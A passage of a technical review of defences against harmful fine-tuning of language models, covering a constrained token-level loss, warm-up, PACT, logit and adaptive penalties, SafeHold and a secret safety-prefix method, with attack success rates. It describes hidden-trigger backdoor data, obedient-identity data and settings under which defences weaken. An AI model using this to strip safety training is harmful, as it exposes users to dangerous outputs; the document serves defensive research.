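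A rough calculation suggests how much the loss slows training. If a token's log probability rises at a speed proportional to its weight, raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about twice as much training as with cross-entropy at β = 0.5, and about 160 times as much at β = 2. Raising it from a millionth to 0.5 takes about 54 times as much training as with cross-entropy, even at β = 0.5. These figures won't hold exactly in real training, where all tokens share the same model parameters and the optimiser rescales the gradients, but the loss should still slow the learning of very unlikely openings more than ordinary ones.

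The weight starts at 1 and is never negative, so the loss can slow the push towards a customer's token but cannot reverse it. If a harmful opening becomes likely anyway, perhaps after one large early step or because training on later tokens changed the shared weights, training on the customer's harmful examples with this loss will not make it less likely again. An explicit penalty on the KL divergence from the aligned model would push the model back towards the aligned one, and that push generally grows as the two move apart.

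### The loss as reinforcement learning

Qi and colleagues also derive their loss from reinforcement learning, treating each token as an action. The customer's task supplies a reward for a finished answer. At each position the model gains an advantage $A_t$, which is how much better its choice of next token is, on average, than the aligned model's. It also pays for moving away from the aligned model:

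$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E} \sum_{t} \Big[ A_t - \beta_t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{aligned}}\big) \Big]$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the price of divergence at position $t$. Earlier work had found the best possible model for this kind of problem. It gives each candidate token $z$ the probability

$$\pi^*(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{aligned}}(z)\, e^{V^*(z)/\beta_t}$$

where $V^*(z)$ is the reward the best model can expect after choosing $z$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a high price, the exponent is small and the model stays close to the aligned one. Taking logarithms gives $V^*(z) = \beta_t \log\big(\pi^*(z)/\pi_{\text{aligned}}(z)\big) + \beta_t \log Z$, so the value of a token can be calculated from the two models' probabilities without knowing the reward.

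This is convenient because a customer's file contains no rewards, only example answers. Qi and colleagues assume that each example token is better than what the aligned model would have written there. They take the probability that this is true to be the sigmoid of the token's value minus the average value of the aligned model's own choices. Substituting the formula for the value makes $\log Z$ cancel and leaves

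$$\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)} + \beta_t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}} \,\|\, \pi^*\big)\right)$$

The paper writes this divergence in the opposite direction, which doesn't affect the argument. A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping it can only make the sigmoid smaller, which gives a lower bound. Maximising this bound, with the fine-tuned model in place of $\pi^*$, is the same as minimising the constrained objective.

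The derivation explains why $\beta_t$ works as a strength setting and why it can differ between positions. It is less reassuring about how far the model can drift, because the term that Qi and colleagues drop grows as the models diverge. The bound is therefore loosest when a provider would most want it to be tight. The final loss also depends only on the probability of the example token. Without a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary, it lacks the restoring force described above.

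Without that penalty, the method adds little computation. The aligned model's probability for each training token never changes, so the provider computes these probabilities in one pass before training and stores one number per token. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on dialogue summaries took 910 seconds with the constrained objective and 865 without it. Across the three ordinary tasks that Qi and colleagues timed, the constrained objective added 5% to 7% to the training time.

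### Results against harmful data

Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later tokens. This constrains the first five tokens fairly strongly, while the rest of the answer trains almost as usual. They also warmed up the learning rate over the first ten steps.

They tested the loss on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT against three kinds of harmful data from the 2023 work. One file held 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Another held 100 obedient-identity conversations, extended by hand from the original ten to suit a batch size of 64. The hidden-trigger file held 200 examples, half with the trigger and half without. Training on either 100-example file lasted 25 epochs, or at most 50 gradient steps. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on the 330 test instructions, averaged over three runs.

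| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, standard | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, standard | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Hidden trigger, trigger absent | 7.6% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Hidden trigger, trigger present | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |

The constrained objective removed most but not all of the damage from fine-tuning. ASR was below 2% in every case before fine-tuning. With this objective, the highest ASR after fine-tuning was 10.9% on Llama, with the hidden trigger present, and 9.1% on Gemma, after training on the obedient-identity data. The objective helped against the hidden trigger even though the provider knew nothing about it. The aligned model gave harmful openings a low probability with or without the trigger, so the constraint applied to them in the same way.

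These 2024 results come from two small models that their developers have since superseded. Later tests by other groups suggest that the effect carries over to somewhat newer models. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) reports an ASR after harmful fine-tuning of 4.3% on Llama-3.1-8B and 13.7% on Qwen2.5-7B with this loss, compared with about 97% without it.

Qi and colleagues also compared their loss with Vaccine, which hardens the model before the customer's data arrives. Vaccine barely helped in their tests, with an ASR of 87.3% after training on the harmful examples and 78.2% after training on the obedient-identity data. Combining the constrained objective with the recovery training described earlier, in which a model learns to break off a harmful answer, did not consistently lower ASR. It fell from 8.1% to 3.0% with the obedient-identity data, but rose slightly for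 the harmful examples, from 4.6% to 5.2%, and for the hidden trigger, from 10.9% to 12.7%. With the loss in place, the depth of the original safety training seems to matter little.

All this data predates the loss, and Qi and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the loss may find ways around it. They present the method mainly as support for their argument that safety training should affect more than the first few tokens of an answer.

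### Results on ordinary tasks

A defence is useless to customers if it stops the model from learning, so the same paper measured performance on three ordinary tasks, with three epochs of training on each. It scored dialogue summaries and database queries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the model's output shares with a reference answer. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it used the percentage of correct answers.

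On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the constrained objective scored slightly lower than standard fine-tuning on two of the tasks. The summary score fell from 51.7 to 50.1 and the database score from 99.1 to 98.5, both still far above the aligned model's scores before fine-tuning, 25.5 and 14.9. Mathematics accuracy fell more, from 41.7% to 37.4%. Since the model started at 25.5%, the constrained objective lost about a quarter of the improvement from standard fine-tuning. The objective made little difference on Gemma, where mathematics accuracy was 63.6% with it and 63.3% without it, and the other two scores changed by less than a point.

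The loss also kept Llama safer on these tasks. Its ASR was 3.2% after each of the summary and database tasks, compared with 23.4% and 15.4% respectively after standard fine-tuning. The comparison is not very informative for Gemma, because standard fine-tuning raised its ASR only from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9%.

A model can still learn a new format when the loss holds back its first five tokens, probably partly because the constraint slows harmful openings much more than ordinary ones. The first word of a summary is unlikely under the aligned model, but a harmful opening after a harmful request is far less likely. The ordinary runs were also longer, with more than 600 steps of training on summaries or database queries, which gives the probability of even a slowed token time to change. A much longer run on harmful data might therefore do more damage than these tests found.

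### Why the constraint covers only the opening

Qi and colleagues repeated the Llama-2-7B-Chat experiments with the same β at every token to test whether the position of the constraint matters. The first three rows of the table show ASR (lower is better), and the last three show task scores (higher is better).

| | Standard | β = 0.1 throughout | β = 0.5 throughout | β = 2 throughout | Stronger on first five tokens |
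|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 86.2% | 7.2% | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 41.6% | 17.1% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| Hidden trigger present | 90.9% | 74.4% | 24.3% | 1.4% | 10.9% |
| Summaries | 51.7 | 51.7 | 49.8 | 42.5 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 99.1 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 92.6 | 98.5 |
| Mathematics | 41.7% | 39.4% | 34.8% | 2.1% | 37.4% |

The most informative comparison is between β = 0.1 throughout and the chosen settings, which differ only at the first five tokens. Strengthening the constraint there cut ASR after fine-tuning on the harmful examples from 86.2% to 4.6%. This is good evidence for the shallow-alignment theory, because the loss function for every later token stayed the same. It doesn't rule out other factors, since harmful fine-tuning still changed the rest of the model and the tests asked each harmful question in only one way.

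A strong constraint on every token (β = 2) gave the best protection, but mathematics accuracy fell to 2.1%, far below the 25.5% that the model scored before any fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues do not explain the collapse. Possibly fine-tuning disrupted the model's own way of answering without teaching it the customer's. With a weaker constraint on every token (β = 0.5), mathematics accuracy was lower than with the chosen settings and all three kinds of harmful data did more damage, so concentrating the constraint on the opening tokens was better for both accuracy and safety.

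In the table, even setting β = 0.1 for every token, which should be close to standard fine-tuning, lowered mathematics accuracy from 41.7% to 39.4%. About half of the accuracy lost under the chosen settings therefore came from the weak constraint on later tokens, which contributes little to safety, and the other half from the constraint on the opening tokens. A provider could perhaps recover some accuracy by using plain cross-entropy after the fifth token, though Qi and colleagues did not report testing this.

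### Learning-rate warm-up

Warm-up turned out to matter for Constrained SFT. At the first training step the two models are identical, so every log ratio is zero and every token weight is 1, whatever β is. The first step is therefore the same as in standard fine-tuning. The weight on a token falls only after the token has become more likely, so a few full-sized steps can make harmful openings common before the constraint takes effect. The loss cannot push them back down, so the damage remains. Warm-up keeps the first steps small, which gives the token weights time to fall while the model is still close to where it started.

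Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with and without warm-up, using both losses. The table shows ASR after each run.

| Fine-tuning data | Standard | Standard with warm-up | Constrained, no warm-up | Constrained with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Hidden trigger present | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
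| Summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

With the obedient-identity data, neither measure was sufficient alone. The constrained objective left an ASR of 69.6% without warm-up, only ten points lower than with no defence, and 8.1% with warm-up. With the harmful examples, the constraint accounted for most of the reduction in ASR, and warm-up removed most of what was left. With the hidden trigger, warm-up made almost no difference once the constraint was in place.

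When the fine-tuning data was harmless, learning-rate warm-up alone gave most of the safety benefit. On dialogue summaries it gave nearly all of it, and the constrained objective without warm-up did nothing useful. On database queries the constrained objective alone brought ASR down to 2.0%, but warm-up alone was almost as good. Warm-up alone also gave higher accuracy on mathematics, at 41.6% against 37.4% with the constrained objective. A provider worried only about careless customers could therefore keep the standard loss and change the learning-rate schedule. The constrained objective is worth using when the data may be harmful, because warm-up alone left ASR between 44.8% and 89.4% in the tests with harmful data.

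Warm-up accounts for nearly all of the apparent benefit of setting β = 0.1 throughout. Harm from the obedient-identity data fell from 79.5% with the standard loss and no warm-up to 41.6% with β = 0.1, but the β = 0.1 runs used warm-up, and the standard loss with warm-up gave 44.8%. The small-β formula also predicts that the two losses will give similar results.

Later work supports the idea that large training steps cause much of the damage from harmless data. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) attributes the damage more to poor training choices than to an unavoidable conflict between safety and learning. Choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5%. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) examined unusual harmless examples that are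 especially damaging to safety, and found that harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above $5 \times 10^{-5}$, more than twice the rate that Qi and colleagues used for Llama. Both results concern the learning rate over a whole run, so they only indirectly support a ten-step warm-up.

Measurements of models' internal activations also suggest that the start of fine-tuning is especially important. Researchers can find a direction in these activations that controls refusal. Strengthening it makes the model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked this direction over ten epochs of fine-tuning on reasoning problems and general conversation. In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, it drifted throughout training but most sharply early on, with a pronounced shift after one epoch. They then added a penalty and found that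 it worked better when it was strong at first and gave way to ordinary fine-tuning. However, their early stage is much longer than ten steps, and their penalty acts on activations at every layer instead of on the first output tokens.

A low learning rate has limits as a defence. *DataRx* (2026) compared learning rates of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2 \times 10^{-4}$ on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models. The higher rate reduced safety much more on most tasks, but it also usually gave better accuracy, so a provider that lowers the rate may give its customers a worse model. Mistral, which had the weakest safety training of the three, became substantially less safe even at the lower rate.

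## Later token-level objectives and results on newer models

Since 2024, several groups have used the constrained objective as a baseline when testing new defences. Their results for it on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models range from nearly full protection to almost none. Some of the new defences also limit how far a model's output probabilities can move, but they choose what to protect based more on the words or the apparent risk of the data than on position in the answer.

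### The constrained objective in other groups' tests

The best results come from Goel and colleagues, who trained five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples for 20 epochs. With the constrained objective, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 4.3% and 14.0%. The protection carried over to other benchmarks. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, an average of 10.9% of answers were harmful with the objective, compared with 85.3% without it.

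Data that was less obviously harmful did more damage. When the data contained a hidden trigger, ASR with the trigger present was 21.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and between 42% and 46% on Llama-3.2-3B and two Qwen2.5 models. Qi and colleagues had measured 10.9% on Llama 2. With obedient-identity data, the constrained objective lowered ASR on Qwen2.5-7B only from 22.8% to 20.2%.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, which proposes a rival loss called PACT, reports much weaker protection from the constrained objective. Its experiments used LoRA to fine-tune on 4,500 examples from an ordinary task and 500 harmful ones. The ordinary tasks were solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), labelling the sentiment of film reviews, and sorting news stories by topic. The table gives task accuracy and ASR on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HarmBench. In each cell, the first figure is for standard fine-tuning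 and the second is for the constrained objective.

| Model and task | Accuracy | StrongREJECT ASR | HarmBench ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 81.7% → 56.0% | 71.3% → 10.9% | 94.5% → 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, film reviews | 95.9% → 92.3% | 92.7% → 15.9% | 95.0% → 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 89.9% → 89.3% | 83.7% → 16.9% | 95.0% → 45.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 75.6% → 77.6% | 81.5% → 61.3% | 87.0% → 78.5% |
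| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 46.4% → 43.7% | 63.3% → 13.1% | 77.0% → 34.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 75.7% → 78.6% | 89.5% → 26.5% | 86.0% → 42.5% |

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics under the constrained objective did not improve on its original score of 56.6%, and the model then complied with 80% of HarmBench requests. Llama-3.1-8B learned the mathematics task but lost most of its safety. The objective did better in the other four cases, but the HarmBench attack success rate was still between 34.5% and 45.5%, whereas no model had exceeded 16% before fine-tuning.

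Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, found that the constrained objective gave moderate protection when they trained all the weights on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. On mathematics data, it lowered the harmful score from 27.6% to 17.6% on Llama3-8B, from 27.3% to 13.7% on Gemma2-9B and from 27.3% to 18.3% on Qwen2.5-14B, with little or no loss of accuracy. Llama's 17.6% was close to the 15.1% that standard fine-tuning gave on clean data.

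The objective barely helped Llama3-8B on the other two tasks. The harmful score fell only from 34.2% to 29.3% with film reviews and from 31.0% to 29.2% with news topics, and accuracy dropped by more than six points on both. The answers in these tasks are short labels, so a constraint on the first five tokens probably covers them entirely. But the PACT team found that Qwen2.5-7B's safety on HarmBench was damaged least on these same tasks, so the type of task does not predict how well the objective works.

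### Why the tests disagree

The four groups trained and tested their models very differently. The step counts below follow from the other settings, and the column for Goel and colleagues describes their main test.

| | Qi and colleagues | Goel and colleagues | *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 100 of 100 | 300 of 300 | 500 of 5,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
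| Batch size | 64 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Training steps | up to 50 | about 750 | about 7,500 | about 500 |
| Learning rate | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Weights trained | all | LoRA or all | LoRA | all |
| Judge | GPT-4, top score only | language model | Llama Guard 3 | BeaverTails model |

Some of these differences are unlikely to explain the gap. When Goel and colleagues ran the constrained objective on Qwen2.5-7B, ASR was 11.3% with LoRA and 13.7% with all weights trained. When they mixed harmful examples into Alpaca at a harmful ratio of 9%, close to the PACT team's 10%, ASR on the same model was 5.3%. On HarmBench, they measured 6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 5.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, where the PACT team measured 80.0% and 78.5%, so the benchmark is not the cause either.

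The number of training steps is a more likely explanation. Since the constrained objective only slows the learning of harmful openings, its protection should weaken over a long run. With batches of two, the PACT team trained for about 150 times as many steps as Qi and colleagues did on harmful data, although only about a fifth of those batches would have contained a harmful example. Liu and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. When they increased the data from 500 to 2,500 examples at the same harmful ratio, the harmful score under the constrained objective rose from 17.7% to 22.0%, while under standard fine-tuning it stayed at about 24%. None of these groups varied the number of steps alone, so this remains a guess.

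Learning rate and warm-up also matter. Goel and colleagues tried rates from $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to $2 \times 10^{-4}$ on Qwen2.5-3B and found that the constrained objective was much less safe at the higher rates. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama3-8B, the harmful score was 13.9% at $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and 29.3% at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The PACT paper lists the optimiser, learning rate, epochs and batch size, but no warm-up and no values of β for the constrained objective. If its baseline had no warm-up, it would be weaker than the method Qi and colleagues described.

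The judges also differ. Llama Guard 3 labels an answer safe or unsafe, so it may count partly harmful answers that Qi and colleagues would not. But the judge can't fully explain the differences, because under Llama Guard 3 the same Qwen model scored 10.9% on one set of requests and 80.0% on another. The mathematics was also scored differently. Goel and colleagues measured 89.2% for Qwen2.5-7B before any fine-tuning, while the PACT team measured 56.6%. The accuracy lost in the PACT tests may therefore come more from models failing to learn the expected answer format than from weaker mathematics. In Goel and colleagues' tests, the constrained objective beat standard fine-tuning on this benchmark for all five models.

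All three groups were promoting their own defences, so they had less reason to tune the constrained objective than their own methods. Their results are reliable evidence that the objective is sensitive to its training settings, but weaker evidence of how well it could perform with careful tuning.

### PACT: protecting refusal words wherever they occur

PACT limits changes to a small set of words instead of a stretch of the answer. To find the words, the provider has the aligned model answer harmful questions, then feeds those answers to both the aligned model and its base model. At each position it records how much more probability the aligned model gives to each token $v$ in the vocabulary, and averages the difference over all questions and positions:

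$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

PACT uses the 50 tokens with the highest $d(v)$ as safety tokens and makes a new list for each model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot" and "provide", but also "or", "but" and a comma.

To check that the list matters, the team changed these tokens' logits while Qwen2.5-7B answered harmful prompts. Adding 5 to each logit, which multiplies a token's odds against the unchanged tokens by about 148, cut ASR from 33.5% to 0.5%. Doing the same to 50 random tokens gave an ASR of 35.0%. Blocking the safety tokens raised ASR only to 41.5%, so the model could often refuse without them. Making "I" and "cannot" so much more likely would probably make a model refuse harmless requests too, so the drop to 0.5% is less impressive than it looks.

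During the customer's training, PACT adds a KL penalty on the safety tokens to the usual loss. Let $W$ be the set of 50 tokens and $p_t$ the reference model's probabilities at position $t$. The provider multiplies each safety token's probability by its score $d(v)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives a target $q_t$:

$$q_t(v) = \frac{p_t(v)\, d(v)}{\sum_{u \in W} p_t(u)\, d(u)}$$

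The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v \in W} q_t(v) \log \frac{q_t(v)}{\tilde{\pi}_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $T$ is the length of the answer, $\tilde{\pi}_\theta$ is the fine-tuned model's distribution restricted to the safety tokens, and $\lambda$ is 3.

The penalty keeps the model close to the reference but also pushes it towards higher-scoring safety tokens, because only the target includes the scores $d(v)$. Suppose the reference gives two safety tokens equal probability and their scores are 0.3 and 0.1. The target probabilities are then 0.75 and 0.25, so a model that matched the reference exactly would still incur a penalty of about 0.13, and training would raise the probability of the first token. This may help explain why some models ended up safer than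 they began. On Llama-3.1-8B, the HarmBench ASR was 9.5% before fine-tuning and 0% after training with PACT on data that included harmful examples.

The reference needs a correction when the customer's example is itself harmful. The aligned model then has to predict each token after reading the start of a harmful answer, and it gives refusal words little probability there, as the shallow-alignment experiments showed. PACT therefore computes a second set of logits from the aligned model, with the request removed and only the answer so far visible, and mixes the two:

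$$z_t = (1 - c_t)\, z_t^{\text{full}} + c_t\, z_t^{\text{no request}}, \qquad c_t = \sigma\big(I_t^{\text{fine-tuned}} - I_t^{\text{no request}}\big)$$

$I_t$ measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the 50 safety tokens, as the fraction of them needed to cover 90% of their combined probability. A model that is likely to refuse puts most of that probability on one or two words, so a high value for the fine-tuned model suggests that harmful text has weakened its tendency to refuse. If the fine-tuned model needs 20 tokens and the no-request version needs 2, the gap is 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.36 and $c_t$ is about 0.59. With no gap, $c_t$ is 0.5. The gap always lies between −1 and 1, so $c_t$ stays between 0.27 and 0.73, and the correction is never fully on or off at the start of an answer. The correction fades further into the answer.

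The PACT paper compares the method with two defences that restrict the weights. Safe LoRA projects the LoRA update onto directions that separate the aligned model's weights from an unaligned model's, and AsFT penalises updates that stray from those directions. The table gives accuracy, then HarmBench ASR, in the same tests as before.

| Model and task | Safe LoRA | AsFT | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
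| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 73.7%, 44.5% | 80.5%, 48.0% | 80.9%, 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, film reviews | 92.6%, 95.0% | 95.4%, 93.5% | 92.8%, 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 91.1%, 95.0% | 89.1%, 70.5% | 89.1%, 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 72.9%, 9.0% | 78.1%, 95.0% | 75.8%, 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 39.9%, 13.0% | 43.6%, 7.0% | 44.2%, 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 78.7%, 57.0% | 73.6%, 87.0% | 79.8%, 14.5% |

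PACT had the lowest HarmBench ASR in every row, and its accuracy was at most about three points below that of standard fine-tuning. Safe LoRA and AsFT each failed almost completely in some settings. Safe LoRA kept Llama-3.1-8B safe, but the model scored slightly lower on mathematics than before training.

PACT also remained effective at a harmful ratio of 30%, with a HarmBench ASR of 11.0% on Qwen2.5-7B. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B with news data, adding 500 safety examples to the customer's fine-tuning data left the HarmBench ASR at 84.5%, while PACT brought it to 1.0%. PACT took 1.6 times as long as standard fine-tuning and used 1.8 times the memory.

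The team added the method's parts one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B, with news data and a harmful ratio of 10%, to find out which ones matter.

| Version | Accuracy | StrongREJECT ASR | HarmBench ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on the full vocabulary | 89.3% | 36.7% | 73.0% |
| KL penalty on the 50 safety tokens | 88.5% | 25.9% | 69.0% |
| With token weights | 89.2% | 18.9% | 51.5% |
| With the corrected reference | 88.7% | 6.7% | 10.5% |
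| With the correction fading (full PACT) | 89.1% | 5.8% | 13.5% |

Restricting the penalty to 50 tokens lowered the HarmBench ASR by four points, while correcting the reference lowered it by 41, far more than any other step. The evidence for focusing on a few tokens is weaker because the team did not also try the corrected reference with the full vocabulary. Any KL penalty may work well as long as its reference still refuses.

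Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, use a much simpler penalty on words. They choose "I", "cannot" and "can't" by hand from typical refusals, and penalise the squared difference between the aligned and fine-tuned models' logits for one or more of these words at every position. After LoRA training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 62.3% of the time without the penalty and 0% with it. Llama 3's rate was 47.3% without a penalty and 4.0% with a penalty on "I" and "cannot", compared with 12.7% before fine-tuning.

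Keeping a token's logit fixed does not keep its probability fixed. If "I" has a logit of 5 and the only other candidate has a logit of 0, the probability of "I" is 99.3%. If training raises the other logit to 10 and leaves that of "I" unchanged, the probability falls to 0.7%, but the penalty is still zero. The method worked anyway, perhaps because updates that made harmful openings more likely also changed the penalised logits. Bach and Tran generally used a stronger penalty for riskier datasets, which a provider could do only if it already knew how risky a customer's dataset was.

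### Tying the penalty to risk

A provider can estimate the risk during training. Goel and colleagues' adaptive regularisation uses a KL penalty over the full vocabulary, which can pull a drifted model back, and adjusts its strength to each batch. A safety critic gives the batch a risk score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\rho)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \rho\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{aligned}}\big), \qquad \rho = 0.1 + 0.8\, s$$

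The loss is nine-tenths cross-entropy for a batch with a score of 0 and nine-tenths penalty for a batch with a score of 1.

Goel and colleagues built two critics. One is a linear classifier that takes the aligned model's internal state at the end of the request as input. It separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.9 on every model family. The other uses a language model, gpt-oss-20b, to grade answers for harm from 1 to 5. Both critics gave similar protection.

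On wholly harmful data, ASR was between 1.7% and 9.1% across the five models, slightly lower than with the constrained objective on four of them and equal on the fifth. The reduction was larger with a hidden trigger, where ASR on Qwen2.5-7B was 13.0%, against 46.0% for the constrained objective. It was small with obedient-identity data, from 20.2% to 16.0% on the same model, because the requests are harmless and give the critic little to detect.

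When all the data is harmful, adaptive regularisation does about as well as a strong fixed penalty. A fixed loss with nine-tenths of its weight on the penalty gave an ASR of 9.3% on Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 9.1% and 6.7% for the adaptive version. Adapting should help on ordinary data, where a strong fixed penalty would hold back learning, but Goel and colleagues tested the fixed penalties only on harmful data, so the benefit is still unclear. After training on mathematics, adaptive regularisation was more accurate than the constrained objective on three models and less accurate on two, always by less than three points.

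*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) adjusts training more finely, within a single answer. A guardrail model, normally used to filter finished text, scores the answer as it unfolds. Training then reinforces the safe segments and suppresses the unsafe ones, using a KL penalty towards the aligned model. This suits answers that begin harmlessly and turn harmful later. In Liu and colleagues' test on Llama3-8B with mathematics data, the method had a harmful score of 16.8%, close to the constrained objective's 17.6%, but its accuracy was 57.1% against 67.6%. On Gemma2-9B, its harmful score was lower, at 10.0% against 13.7%.

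### When a refusal does not last

A defence that protects only the opening assumes that a model which starts to refuse will go on refusing. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found that this assumption can fail after harmful fine-tuning. They trained the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful coding examples with no defence, then gave it 110 HarmBench requests. For 32 of these, the model's probability of opening with a refusal was above 0.9, yet 22 of the 32 answers later turned harmful. In Qi and colleagues' experiments with base models, opening with a refusal had nearly always been enough to keep the answer safe.

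Tian and colleagues' own defence, SafeHold, therefore trains the whole refusal. The provider picks eight harmful prompts and one fixed refusal of two sentences, and computes the aligned model's probabilities for the first answer token to each prompt. At every step of the customer's training, it adds two terms to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + 0.6\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{first token}} + 1.0\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$$

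The first-token term is the average KL divergence between the current and aligned models' predictions at the start of the answer. The refusal term is the cross-entropy loss on every token of the fixed refusal.

The team trained five models with LoRA on 300 general harmful examples for 600 steps and tested them on three sets of requests for malicious code. A judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and any score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack, a stricter rule than Qi and colleagues used. The average ASR was 52.0% before fine-tuning, and afterwards it was 95.1% without a defence and 23.1% with SafeHold. SafeHold therefore made these models refuse some requests they had previously answered.

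Keeping only the first-token term left the average ASR at 71.9%. Adding the first token of the refusal lowered it to 61.7%. Training on the full refusal without the first-token term gave 43.3%, and using both terms gave 23.1%. Increasing the weight of the first-token term did not make up for leaving out the refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, with the first-token term alone, ASR was 76.7% at a weight of 0.6, 47.2% at 1.5 and 92.4% at 3.0. Because these results are erratic and come from a single random seed, small differences are unreliable, but the gap between 71.9% and 23.1% is more trustworthy because it is averaged over five models and three benchmarks.

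This shows that a model can keep much of its original first-token behaviour on a few prompts and still become unsafe. It does not directly test the constrained objective, which covers the first five tokens of every customer example and uses no prompts from the provider.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety despite the first-token constraint. After Goel and colleagues trained models on mathematics alone, the attack success rate (ASR) under the constrained objective was 22.3% on Phi-3.5-mini and 20.0% on Qwen2.5-3B. Standard fine-tuning gave Qwen2.5-3B a lower ASR of 14.0%. Both Llama models stayed below 4%. Refusals usually begin in the first tokens, but constraining those tokens does not guarantee that the model will keep refusing. A provider using the constrained objective would still need to test each finished model on harmful requests, even when it trusts the customer's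 data.

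## A secret safety prefix learned during fine-tuning

In 2024, Wang and colleagues proposed a defence that, unlike the token-level objectives, keeps the standard loss. It changes the training data so that the model learns to refuse harmful requests when a secret string of random tokens is present. They call the method Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment because it borrows a technique that attackers use to plant hidden behaviour.

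### The three steps

The provider first prepares the safety examples. Wang and colleagues chose 11 harmful questions, one for each category of prohibited use in Qi and colleagues' 2023 benchmark, and had Llama-2-7B-Chat write the refusals. Each example begins with the secret string, followed by the same system prompt as the customer's examples. The string is a 150-token jumble of symbols, scraps of code and word fragments from several languages.

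The provider then trains the model on the customer's file and the marked examples together, leaving the customer's examples exactly as they were.

Once the model is in use, the provider puts the string before the system prompt of every request, whether or not the request looks harmful. The customer never sees the string.

Wang and colleagues say the string should not change the meaning of the request, so they put it before the system prompt, where it doesn't interrupt other text. Customers should also not be able to guess it, which rules out a stock sentence such as "You are a helpful assistant."

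### The loss and the backdoor analogy

Let $s_i$, $u_i$ and $y_i$ be the system prompt, user's message and answer in the customer's example number $i$. The provider's safety example number $j$ has a system prompt $s_j$, a harmful question $u_j$ and a refusal $r_j$. Write $b$ for the secret string and $b \,\Vert\, s_j$ for the system prompt with the string in front. With $N$ customer examples and $M$ safety examples, training minimises

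$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid s_i, u_i) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{M} -\log \pi_\theta(r_j \mid b \,\Vert\, s_j, u_j)$$

Both sums are the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with no special weights. Without $b$, the formula would describe simple mixing, so the two defences differ during training only by the 150 extra tokens in each safety example. The loss covers only the answers, so it doesn't train the model to write out the string.

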